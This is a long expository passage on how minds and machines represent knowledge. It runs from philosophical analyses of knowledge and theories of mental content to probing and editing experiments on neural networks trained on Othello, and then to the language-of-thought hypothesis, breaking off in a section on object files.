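# How Knowledge Is Represented Inside Minds and Machines

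## The kinds of knowledge and what it means to represent them

Knowledge representation is the study of how a mind, a brain or a machine holds what it knows. Philosophers have studied the subject since at least Aristotle. Cognitive scientists and computer scientists took it up in the twentieth century, when they began to describe thinking as storing and processing structures that carry information. People, animals and some machines act differently depending on what they know, so something inside them must differ too. Researchers still disagree about what differs, partly because "know" covers several different things.

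A postman who has worked in one town for years knows that the station is north of the river. He also knows how to ride a loaded bicycle over the cobbles behind the church, and he knows what the main square looks like, well enough to recognise it from a photograph of one corner.

His knowledge about the station is propositional knowledge, which is knowledge that something is the case. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, rather than the sentence itself, and it is either true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who could have said in Italian that the earth moves and would have expressed the same proposition, and the same belief, as an English speaker today. Propositional knowledge can also be described without the word "that". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*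 (2001), someone who knows whether the shop is open, or knows who won the election, has propositional knowledge because they know the proposition that answers the question.

Riding the bicycle is know-how. The postman may be unable to explain how he balances, and someone who has memorised a cycling manual may still fall off. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this contrast famous in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). Kremer recounts in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context* that Ryle was attacking the doctrine that an action counts as intelligent only because the agent is also inwardly considering propositions. Some philosophers still hold that know-how is knowledge of truths.

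The postman's knowledge of the square is harder to classify. Part of it is propositional, such as knowing that the fountain stands to the left of the town hall. But he also seems to have a familiarity with the place that no list of truths would give a stranger. Philosophers call direct knowledge of a thing acquaintance. Bertrand Russell's 1912 chapter *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* defines it very strictly, so that a person is acquainted only with what they are aware of without any inference or knowledge of truths. When Russell looked at a table, he was acquainted with a colour, a shape and a hardness, but he knew the table itself only by description, as the physical object that causes those appearances. By that standard the postman has never been acquainted with the square. Everyday English is looser. A person knows Vancouver if they have spent time there, and the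 postman knows the square in that sense.

### Information, belief and knowledge

One thing carries information about another if learning the state of the first reduces uncertainty about the second. The water level shown on a bridge gauge, for example, carries information about how much rain fell in the hills. The gauge has no beliefs, because to believe a proposition is to take it to be true. Knowledge differs from belief in that what is known must be true. Mikhailov (2019), in *Computational Knowledge Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example that one can believe that two times two is five but cannot know it. Mikhailov adds that computer scientists and cognitive scientists often drop this distinction and use "knowledge representation" to mean only the representation of information or of propositional content. A "knowledge base" in their sense can contain many mistakes.

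A belief can be true without being knowledge. Someone who is sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. The textbook definition of knowledge is therefore justified true belief, where justification means roughly good evidence.

That definition fails too, as an example from Russell shows. The postman glances at the station clock, which reads ten past eight. It is ten past eight, but the clock stopped at ten past eight the evening before. His belief is true, and he has good reason for it, since the clock has been right every other morning. But he does not know the time, because his belief is true only by luck. Such cases are now named after Edmund Gettier, whose *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) used two of them to refute the definition. In both, a person has good evidence for something false and validly infers something else from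 it, and the conclusion is true for an unrelated reason.

Philosophers spent decades looking for what knowledge requires beyond justified true belief. Some proposed that the belief must not rest on a falsehood, as the postman's does when he assumes that the clock is running. Others proposed that the believer would not hold the belief if it were false. The postman fails this test because he would still have read ten past eight at twenty past. Others required a reliable method, or that the fact itself cause the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey records counterexamples to each proposal, along with Linda Zagzebski's general recipe for making more: take a justified but false belief that meets the proposed extra condition, then change the story so that the belief is true by luck. No analysis has won wide acceptance, but nearly all the proposed conditions involve something outside the believer's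 head, such as whether the clock works or what would have happened had the facts been different.

An internal state can be at most part of knowledge, so examining it is not enough to show that someone knows something. For example, two postmen with identical brains, in different towns, could each be looking at a station clock that reads ten past eight. If the first man's clock is running and the second man's stopped last night, only the first man knows the time, but no examination of their brains could show which man he is.

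Timothy Williamson, the best-known opponent of the search for a definition, would agree about the clocks but still object to "inner part". In *A State of Mind*, Williamson (2000) argues that knowing is itself a mental state, just as believing and hoping are. It is factive, meaning that a person can know only truths, and it is the most general factive mental state. Anyone who sees or remembers that it rained thereby knows that it rained, just as anything red or green is thereby coloured. Believing that it is raining is also a mental state, but believing it truly is only being in that state while it rains. This is no more a further state of mind than believing that it is raining while a fire burns elsewhere.

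An obvious objection to treating knowledge as a mental state is that people cannot always tell whether they know something. Williamson's example is a well-informed citizen who has not yet heard that Lincoln has been assassinated. The citizen no longer knows that Lincoln is President, but cannot notice the change. Williamson replies that people can also fail to notice ordinary mental states. A man may sincerely think he does not care who wins a match until he is disappointed by the result and realizes what he was hoping for. In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) calls the view common sense and recalls an English professor at one of his talks who seemed to wonder why anyone needed to argue for it.

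In *The Cost of Treating Knowledge as a Mental State*, Smith sets out an unwelcome consequence of the view. If knowing is a mental state, and two people can be physically identical inside but differ in what they know, then the body and brain do not fix the mind. Many philosophers already accept a version of that, largely because of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. An Earthling's "water" beliefs are about H2O, and those of an exact duplicate on Twin Earth are about the other substance. But Smith points out that this version is mild. A traveller secretly moved to Twin Earth would go on having beliefs about H2O for a good while, and those beliefs would shift only after long contact with the new liquid. In the Lincoln case, the citizen's knowledge goes the moment Lincoln dies, even if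 the citizen is hundreds of miles away, so if knowing is a state of mind, his mind changes at that moment too. Smith treats this sort of consequence as a reason against the view but does not claim that it refutes it, which seems right.

This dispute matters less to the study of representation than one might expect. Williamson and Smith agree that a person's internal physical state does not determine what they know. They disagree about how much of the world the word "mental" covers. On either view, the postman has something in his head that he would lack if he had never learned where the station is, and we can ask what form it takes.

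### Content, vehicle, format and attitude

Knowledge is usually thought to be held in representations, which are states or structures that stand for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* defines a representation as an object with semantic properties, such as being about something or being true. AI researchers often call any internal pattern of activity a representation, but the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the word for patterns that stand for something, such as Paris or cats. There are several rival accounts of what makes a pattern stand for Paris rather than for something else or nothing.

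Four terms help to describe any representation, and the station can illustrate them. A leaflet in the tourist office contains the sentence "The station is north of the river". A map on the office wall shows the station above the blue line that marks the river. When the postman plans his round, a pattern of activity in his brain cells carries the same information. The content of a representation is the information it conveys, here that the station is north of the river. The vehicle is the physical thing that carries the content, here the ink in the leaflet and on the map, and the firing cells in the postman's brain.

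Format is the way a representation is built. The sentence puts words in a grammatical order, and swapping "station" and "river" changes its meaning. The map needs no symbol for "north of" because position on the paper shows direction. So the leaflet and the map can have the same kind of vehicle but different formats. The format of the brain cells' activity is not obvious, and it takes experiments to find out. The activity might have parts that combine as words do, or it might be laid out like a map, or neither.

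Saying that all three share a content is a simplification. A map that shows the station north of the river must also show how far away it is and how far east or west, whereas the sentence leaves all that open. Chalmers allows for this by not requiring contents to have the structure of sentences. One can also treat a map's content as a set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be that would make the map accurate.

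Attitude is the stance a thinker takes towards a content. The postman believes that the station is north of the river. When the railway was still choosing a site, a landowner on the north bank may have wanted the station to be there, a neighbour may have feared that it would be, and an engineer may have supposed that it would be in order to work out the cost of a bridge. Philosophers call such stances propositional attitudes. A belief that does not match the facts is false and has to change, whereas a desire that does not match them is only unsatisfied until the facts change. The difference matters in practice for machines. Chalmers gives the example of a system that represents members of some group as often failing to get loans. This might be a belief about the world or a goal, and someone who discovered only the content could not tell which.

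### Stored and active states, in people and in networks

A postman still knows where the station is when he is asleep. His belief is then dispositional, meaning that it is stored and inactive but can become active. When a visitor asks the way and he works out an answer, the belief is occurrent, or active at that moment. An occurrent belief need not be conscious, since it can guide what a person does without the person noticing. A person can also have information stored without being confident of it. Colin Radford described a man in a history quiz who thinks he is guessing when he says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He gets most of the other answers right too, which suggests that he learned them once and still remembers them. Radford concluded that the man knows the date without believing it. Other philosophers say that he believes it tacitly, or that such a hesitant answer is not knowledge.

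Artificial neural networks have a rough counterpart to the distinction. A network consists of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results, usually with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. If the inputs are 1 and 3, the weights 2 and −0.5, and the constant zero, the total is 2 − 1.5, and the unit outputs 0.5, which is called its activation. Activations change with the input, but the weights stay the same once training has set them. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

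A language model is a network that learns in this way to predict text. It turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called a vector. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer first updates each token's vector with information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then processes each vector separately. The model uses the last token's vector from the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. Given "The capital of France is", a trained model will put most of the probability on "Paris". The software writes a whole answer by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again.

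Chalmers places a network's dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. On this view, what a model has learned about Paris is always in its weights and becomes active when a question about France comes in. The match is not exact, because activations can also store information. If a user mentions at the start of a long conversation that a town has moved its station, the model can use that fact an hour later by drawing on activations from the earlier text, although no weight has changed. Networks have a great advantage as objects of study, because a researcher with access to one can read all its weights and activations, change some of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a human brain.

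The leaflet in the tourist office has a vehicle, a format and a content, at least for people who can read it, but nobody thinks it believes anything. Yet people naturally say that a library is full of knowledge. *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) opens a series of essays by the AI safety researcher Alex Flint on what it would mean for knowledge to build up in any physical thing, including a rock or a map as well as a person. There are therefore two questions. The first is in what form an agent, such as a postman, a mouse or a language model, encodes what it knows. The second is whether a leaflet in a locked and empty office contains knowledge, or only marks from which a reader could get some.

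## When an internal state counts as a representation

*Use and usability* (2026) describes the loosest scientific usage of "representation", in which a state represents anything it carries information about, whether or not that information affects behaviour. A cyclist's pulse quickens as he climbs a hill, so his pulse would represent the slope. A person's heart rate would also represent how excited they are. Most philosophers want a stricter standard, because nearly everything in a body carries information about something else.

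Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) gives a standard that is now common in this debate. An internal state represents a property X if it meets three conditions: it carries information about X, the system uses that information to do something, and the state can misrepresent X. Harding took these conditions from existing philosophy of cognitive science and offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. The third condition is included because people use representations to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. In Harding's example, a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher might suggest that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something in the model can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

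A tree's rings meet only the information condition. A forester can work out the tree's age by counting them, but nothing in the tree responds to their number. A tree sometimes grows two rings in a year with a dry spell, and a forester who counts both gets the age wrong. The mistake is the forester's, because the tree doesn't use its rings to keep track of anything.

An old-fashioned thermostat is a better candidate for having a representation. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and the bend switches the heating on or off, so the strip carries information about the temperature and the thermostat uses it. It is less clear whether the strip can be wrong. If someone stands a lamp under it, the heating goes off although the room is cold. One could say that the strip misrepresents the room's temperature, or that it correctly represents its own. The first description assumes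 that the thermostat's job is to control the room's temperature, and it has that job only because people made it for that purpose. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as a goal, though perhaps without beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. Harding's conditions are therefore easy to meet, and meeting them does not mean that something can think.

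Some neurons in the visual cortex fire most when an edge at a particular angle falls on a particular small patch of the visual field. Their firing carries information about edges, and cells further along the visual pathway depend on it. The firing can also be wrong. In 1984 Rüdiger von der Heydt and colleagues reported that some cells in the monkey's visual cortex fire for illusory edges, the borders people seem to see across blank paper when gaps in the surrounding shapes suggest them. So an edge-detecting neuron can meet all three conditions without a designer, provided detecting edges is its job.

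Some philosophers would drop the condition about error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to the other two but argues that representing something correctly or incorrectly does not explain anything on its own. A postman who is right about where the station is can still fail to reach it because of a puncture. That is true, but the possibility of error also helps distinguish a state that is about the room from one that merely varies with it.

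### What a state is about

Harding's conditions take X as given. A theory of content has to explain why a state represents X and not something else. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of explaining why a state represents cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

Informational theories start from the relation between the rings and the tree's age. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, the probability that it is so is 1. But if a state could mean only what it guarantees, it could never be false. Suppose horses set off a state in an animal's brain, and a cow on a dark night sets it off too. The state then guarantees only that there is a horse or a cow in the dark, and if that is what it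 means, the animal is not mistaken about the cow. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

Dretske answered that the animal acquires the state during a learning period, by the end of which only horses set it off. On his account, this fixes the state's meaning as "horse", so the state is false if a cow later sets it off. But a cow seen on a dark night during the learning period would have set it off too, so it is hard to see why the training limited the meaning to horses. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) calls Dretske's work the most sustained attempt to build representation out of information and locates its difficulty at the same step.

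Teleological theories add that what a state represents depends on its function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. Something with a function can fail to perform it, which allows for a state to misrepresent. Dretske had adopted this approach by 1988, when he held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), looks at the mechanisms that use the state. On her account, its content is the condition that had to hold for those mechanisms to do the work for which evolution preserved them. Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), looks instead at the mechanism that produces the state, and takes the content to be whatever that mechanism has the function of responding to.

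Use-based theories explain a state's content mainly by what the state does now. In 1927 Frank Ramsey suggested that a chicken believes a kind of caterpillar is poisonous if it avoids eating that kind because of unpleasant experiences. Later philosophers developed this into the view that a belief's content is the condition under which the actions it leads to would succeed. Other use-based theories focus on inference. On these theories, a state means "and" if the thinker is ready to infer from it each of the two claims it joins. Nicholas Shea's account, which Harding uses as an illustration, combines several of these ideas. On his account, a state gets its content from a correlation that helps explain how the system performs a task, and a task is something the system does reliably because learning or selection favoured it.

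These theories disagree about what a signal in the frog's visual system represents. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described nerve fibres from the frog's retina that fire when a small dark object moves across its view. The frog snaps at such objects, which in a pond are mostly flies. It will also snap at a pellet rolled past it, and it will starve among dead flies because they do not move. When the fibres fire at a pellet, the signal could mean that there is a fly, or food, or a small dark moving thing.

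The frog is mistaken about the pellet if its signal means fly or food, but not if the signal means a small dark moving thing. A purely informational theory favours the small dark moving thing, because the firing correlates more closely with those than with flies. Millikan's theory favours food, because snapping at and swallowing the object helped ancestral frogs only when it was nourishing, whatever its colour or species. Neander favours the small dark moving thing, or something close to it, because a frog that responds to a pellet has nothing wrong with its eyes. Neander also points out that scientists study how such animals detect prey by varying the size, shape and movement of what they show them, so their explanations need this content.

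Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection cannot settle which of these answers is right. Where all the small dark moving things are flies, a mechanism for catching flies and one for catching small dark moving things will catch the same insects and lead to the same number of offspring. Defenders of teleology reply that selection works through causes, and the insects helped the animal's ancestors because they were nourishing, not because they were dark. This supports counting food as a candidate, but it does not exclude the visual description, because being small, dark and moving also caused the snap.

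Dretske noticed that the problem is less severe for animals with several ways of detecting the same thing. If the sight, buzz and smell of a fly all lead to one state, they have the fly in common, not any particular look or sound. Daniel Dennett instead concluded from the frog that there is no exact fact about what its state means. That seems the most reasonable conclusion for the frog, because it does only one thing with the signal, and "food" and "small dark moving thing" are different contents only for a creature that can treat the two differently.

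### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers can test Harding's conditions in an artificial network. To test for information, they use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. They run the network on many inputs for which they already know that property, train the probe on some of the recorded activations and test it on the rest.

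A successful probe puts a lower limit on how much information there is. Let Z be the property and h the activations. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, measured in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows h. The mutual information is the difference between them:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

If a disc on a board is equally likely to be black or white, H(Z) is 1 bit. Suppose a probe always gives its chosen colour a probability of 90 per cent and is right nine times in ten. Its average loss is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The uncertainty left by the activations cannot be greater than this loss, so they carry at least 0.53 bits about the disc, though a better probe might show that they carry more.

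A probe may read information from a network's activations that the network does not use, much as a forester can read a tree's age from rings the tree does not use. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Harding proposes removing the information about a feature X while leaving everything else alone. If the network then does worse at its task, it was using that information. To test whether a state misrepresents X, researchers take an input that the network gets wrong and shift the activations until probes read the correct value of X from them. If the output improves, the original state misrepresented X. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a representation as both an effect of the feature it stands for and a cause of the model's behaviour.

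It is difficult to erase one kind of information from a model's activations without disturbing others. Harding imagines a model that has to fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us". It correctly rates "waves" above "wave", because the man is singular. Researchers then erase the information about which nouns are singular, and the model rates the two verbs about equally. This doesn't prove that the model was using the number of the nouns, because the same activations may also carry the grammatical structure of the sentence. If the edit scrambled that as well, the model may no longer be able to identify which noun is the subject.

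### The Othello network

The best-known experiment to combine the two methods used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written list of moves gives only the squares the players chose, so one has to work out all the changes of colour to know which moves are legal next.

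Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. Neither received a board or any rules. After training on the random games, the network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

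They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the error rate of about 27 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer were wrong on only 1.7 per cent, against about 26 per cent for the untrained network.

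To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and gradually adjusted the activations until the probe read the disc as black. They had to repeat the change in several successive layers because later layers otherwise restored the original disc from information the edit had not changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. So the network was using the board, and the edited state led it to make the wrong predictions about the real game that a wrong board would produce, which means that the state represents the board on Harding's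 conditions.

A probe with an extra layer is itself a small network, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the worry that the probe, rather than the model, might have computed the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this worry by changing the labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour, and linear probes could then read the board. The two sets of labels differ only by a swap at every turn, but a linear probe cannot make that swap. Li and colleagues had looked for black and white discs, but the network had encoded the board from the player's point of view.

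Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of the board could be guessed without looking inside the network. Garg trained classifiers on a summary of the moves that recorded who had placed a disc on each square and when, but ignored every change of colour. The classifiers got 80 per cent of squares right. The linear probe for black and white discs got only 74 per cent, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks the colour changes. When discs were labelled as the player's or the opponent's instead, the classifiers got 81 per cent and the linear probe 99 per cent. The probe achieved more than nine-tenths of the possible improvement over the classifiers, so most of the original claim holds with these labels.

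Other work has strengthened the case that a network trained on Othello represents the board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the network encodes the board with reusable parts, one vector for each square and another for what is on it. When they used these parts to edit the network's internal state, its predictions remained almost free of errors, even when they changed several squares at once. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and found that their internal states were closely aligned. They regard this as stronger evidence than the probes gave. The similarity shows that the result is not limited to one design, but it cannot show that any of the models uses a representation of the board, so the edits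 matter more.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results. The team gave trained Othello networks small new tasks in which the answer depended only on the board, then tested how the networks extended the answers to other games. If a network organises what it has learned by board, it should give the same answer for any two games that have reached the same position. On a scale from 0 to 1 for this consistency, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. When the team retrained networks to output the board, the predicted boards were often wrong but frequently allowed the same moves as the true ones. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks tend to group positions with the same legal moves.

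The frog's problem also arises here, because a network that only has to find legal moves does not need to distinguish two boards that allow the same moves. The probes can recover almost the whole position, but the network seems to carry less over to new tasks, something like whatever matters for the next move. A theory that ties content to information would favour the view that the network represents the whole board, while one that ties content to use might not.

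A network's behavior also depends on its training games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites earlier findings that a network trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones also makes it produce mostly illegal games. The network trained on random games does not have these faults. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on that network can separate legal moves from illegal ones, and can distinguish moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing and moves out of turn. They have not yet tested whether the network uses this information.

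Researchers often say the Othello network has a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) explains that in this field the phrase now means an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state behind the data, which here is the board. That is weaker than a model an agent uses to predict what will happen next. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the experiments show more than a correlation visible only to researchers, but objects to inferring a general understanding of the world directly from the phrase "world model."

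### Why the best probe may be a poor lever

Li and colleagues successfully used their probe to guide the edit, but this approach will not always work. A linear probe identifies a direction in the space of activations, which is a fixed pattern of weights. Researchers can read along the direction by using those weights to compute a weighted sum of the activations, or steer along it by adding a multiple of the pattern to the activations.

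The direction that best detects a property in a network's activations can differ from the direction in which that property shifts them. Suppose that one activation rises when a text is cheerful but also varies with the text's length, and that a second activation varies only with length. Subtracting the second from the first is the best way to detect cheerfulness, because it cancels the effect of length. But pushing the network along "first minus second" also lowers the second activation, which cheerfulness never does, so the network ends up in a state unlike the one that cheerful texts produce. A more natural push raises only the first activation, which matches the average difference between cheerful and gloomy texts.

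*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, November 2026) tested this in three language models. It compared the steering effects of directions ranging from one that corrects for such irrelevant variation to the plain average difference, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In all three models, the best direction for reading truthfulness or sentiment was not the best for steering it. The best probes scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the average difference. Yet for truthfulness, the best probe moved the models' answers only 21 to 64 per cent as far as the average difference did.

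The gap was smaller for sentiment. The best probe steered about as well as the average difference, and directions in between steered better than either, though this advantage shrank or vanished when the researchers used matching texts for reading and steering. The basic separation held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Sadeghi and Becker studied only single directions calculated from a formula, so probes trained in the usual way might behave somewhat differently. Even so, if an edit along a probe's direction has little effect, that does not show that the network ignores the information, because the network may use it along another direction. The Othello result is unaffected because the edits there succeeded.

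### Belief as a pattern in conduct

Some philosophers think a belief need not be a particular inner state with a particular content, which is what the theories so far have looked for. Dennett, quoted in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), held that the content of an information-bearing state depends on its function in the whole system, and that a belief need not correspond to any single state. In *True Believers* (1981) he argued that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by treating it as rational. They work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. This view is called interpretivism. Dennett gives the example of a remark he heard about a chess program, that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was true and helped predict the program's play, but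 nothing in the code corresponded to it. The habit resulted from many calculations about other things.

Interpretivists disagree about what evidence an interpreter may use. Chalmers contrasts two accounts from the 1970s of how to work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. Donald Davidson's interpreter may use only the stranger's behaviour, while David Lewis's may use every physical fact about the stranger, including facts about his brain. So only Lewis's kind of interpreter could learn anything from editing an Othello network.

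Eric Schwitzgebel's 2002 dispositionalism also locates belief in the whole person. To believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and reason roughly as people expect of someone who believes it. Schwitzgebel describes a man who learns that a bridge on his way to work has closed, but drives towards it as usual the next morning. He would have said that the bridge was closed if someone had asked him at breakfast. Schwitzgebel thinks that the man only partly believes it, and that a full account of his dispositions leaves no further question about whether he still has a stored belief.

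The computer scientist Allen Newell reached a related position from engineering. *The Knowledge Level* (1982) treats knowledge as whatever one has to attribute to an agent to predict its actions from its goals, assuming it chooses actions it knows will achieve them. One can describe an agent at this level without knowing anything about its data structures, and two programs that store their data differently can know the same things. Newell still thought that agents need representations, because structures inside the agent make its knowledge possible, although individual structures need not match individual pieces of knowledge.

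Representationalists reply that behavior is not enough. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an immense table of sensible conversations, prepared in advance. It might behave just like an intelligent person, yet most people would say that it does no thinking. If so, what happens inside a system matters as well as how it behaves. Representationalists also argue that the behavior needs an explanation. It would be strange if the Othello network found legal moves so reliably without keeping track of the discs internally, and experiments found that it does keep track of them.

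The Othello edits are strong evidence that internal states sometimes match the contents we attribute. This is consistent with Dennett's view, since he claimed only that a belief does not need a matching state, and the chess program is still a good example of an attribution without one. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a piece of knowledge has its own internal state, and the answer may differ for the position of a disc and for a style of play.

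In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), Frances Egan accepts that brains contain states used in computation, but denies that contents such as "edge" or "food" belong to the scientific theory of how those states work. A theory of edge detection specifies a mathematical function from light intensities to outputs. If sharp changes in light came mostly from shadows, the same mechanism would compute the same function, but nobody would call it an edge detector. For Egan, "edge" is a gloss that explains how computing the function helps an animal see in its actual surroundings. On this view, we don't have to decide whether the frog's internal state represents food or a small dark moving thing, because a biologist can use the first description to explain how frogs survive and the second to explain how their eyes work.

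Representationalists answer that the relation to edges is part of the explanation, since computing that function would not help the animal unless its outputs lined up with edges. Likewise, the researchers who edited the Othello network could say in advance which moves it should now predict because they described the edit as turning a white disc black, although arithmetic on the network's numbers would have led to the same predictions. Egan can agree that such a gloss is useful, and even that researchers could not manage without it. The remaining dispute is over whether a description that lets researchers predict so much is only a gloss.

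## Propositional knowledge as sentences in the mind

If the postman's brain represents that the station is north of the river, the representation might be structured like the sentence in the tourist leaflet. Jerry Fodor developed this idea in *The Language of Thought* (1975). On his account, someone believes that the station is north of the river if their head contains a symbol with that meaning and the symbol plays the role of a belief in their reasoning and actions. It has parts that stand for the station, the river and the relation of being north of something, and its meaning depends on what its parts mean and how they fit together. Wanting the station to be there would involve the same symbol in a different role.

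The symbols need not be words of a spoken language, so infants and monkeys might have them too. On this view, thinking is a mechanical process that responds to the structure of the symbols. The process produces B from a symbol of the form "A or B" and another of the form "not A", whatever A and B are about.

Fodor's hypothesis combines a claim about what believing is with a claim about the format of what people believe. *The Best Game in Town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022) mainly defends the claim about format and lists six properties that make a format language-like.

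One property of sentence-like representations is that they have discrete constituents, with separate parts for separate features. You can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave "pink" as it was. In a painting of a pink square, the same paint shows both the colour and the shape. Another property is role-filler independence, which means that a part stays the same whatever position it occupies. "John loves Mary" and "Mary love​s John" contain the same two names and the same two roles. A third is predicate-argument structure, in which a predicate such as "is tall" is applied to an argument such as Mary, and the result is true or false. The representation itself must have this structure. A single network unit that switched on when John smokes would lack it, because the unit would have no part for John and none for smoking.

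Logical operators are symbols such as "not", "or" and "if", which work the same way in every sentence. For example, "not" does the same job in "It is not raining" and "The shop is not open". Inferential promiscuity means that a representation can be used in inference automatically, without the help of spoken language. Someone who learns that a bridge is closed may at once expect the bus to be late, without putting it into words. The symbols can also have abstract content. A symbol can stand for bottles in general, whereas a picture of a bottle has to show a particular shape.

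Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do not insist on all six properties, and they accept that minds also use other formats, such as maps and images. They predict that the properties tend to occur together, so finding one in some part of the mind makes the others more likely. This prediction could be false, since a system could easily keep colour and shape separate without having a symbol for "not".

### The systematicity argument

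The best-known argument for the hypothesis comes from a 1988 paper by Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacking connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain the argument with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire".

1. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". There are no "punctate" minds, which could think the one thought but not the other.
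2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If thoughts are structured symbols, the explanation is simple. A mind that can think the first thought has symbols for Ann, Bill, Claire and introducing, and a way of combining them. It needs nothing more for the second.
4. A neural network need not have separate parts for Ann, Bill and Claire, so it could represent one thought and be unable to represent the other. If it can represent both, that still needs explaining.
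5. Human thought therefore uses structured symbols, and a neural network can at most show how the brain implements them.

The same reasoning applies to inference. A process that replaces "Ann" with "someone" will turn "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" into "Someone introduced Bill to Claire", and it will work on any other sentence of that form.

The third premise needs a qualification. A programmer could write a symbolic system with a rule that Ann can only be the introducer, and that system would be punctate. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit this, but point out that the restriction requires an extra rule, while systematicity does not. Paul Smolensky, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main opponents, agreed that getting systematicity from a network takes considerable ingenuity.

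Correct behaviour is not enough to meet the challenge. If a language had only four sentences, speakers who had memorised all four would never make a mistake, but their lists would not explain why every speaker has exactly those four. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed for such cases. In a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences, a speaker might know 100 separate meanings, or 20 word meanings and a rule for combining them. To find out which, we can teach the speaker one sentence containing a new name. Someone who knows the words and the rule will also understand the new name with the other nine predicates, but someone who has memorised a list will not. AI researchers now use tests much like this one.

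### Evidence from perception, infants and monkeys

Much of the recent evidence for the hypothesis comes from experiments in which people are unlikely to be relying on spoken language. In 1992 Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs briefly showed people letters inside different shapes. The letters vanished, the shapes moved, and a letter appeared in one of them. People named the letter faster if it had been in the same shape before than if it had been in a different one. The visual system therefore seems to keep a temporary record of each object, which psychologists call an object file, and to update it as the object moves.

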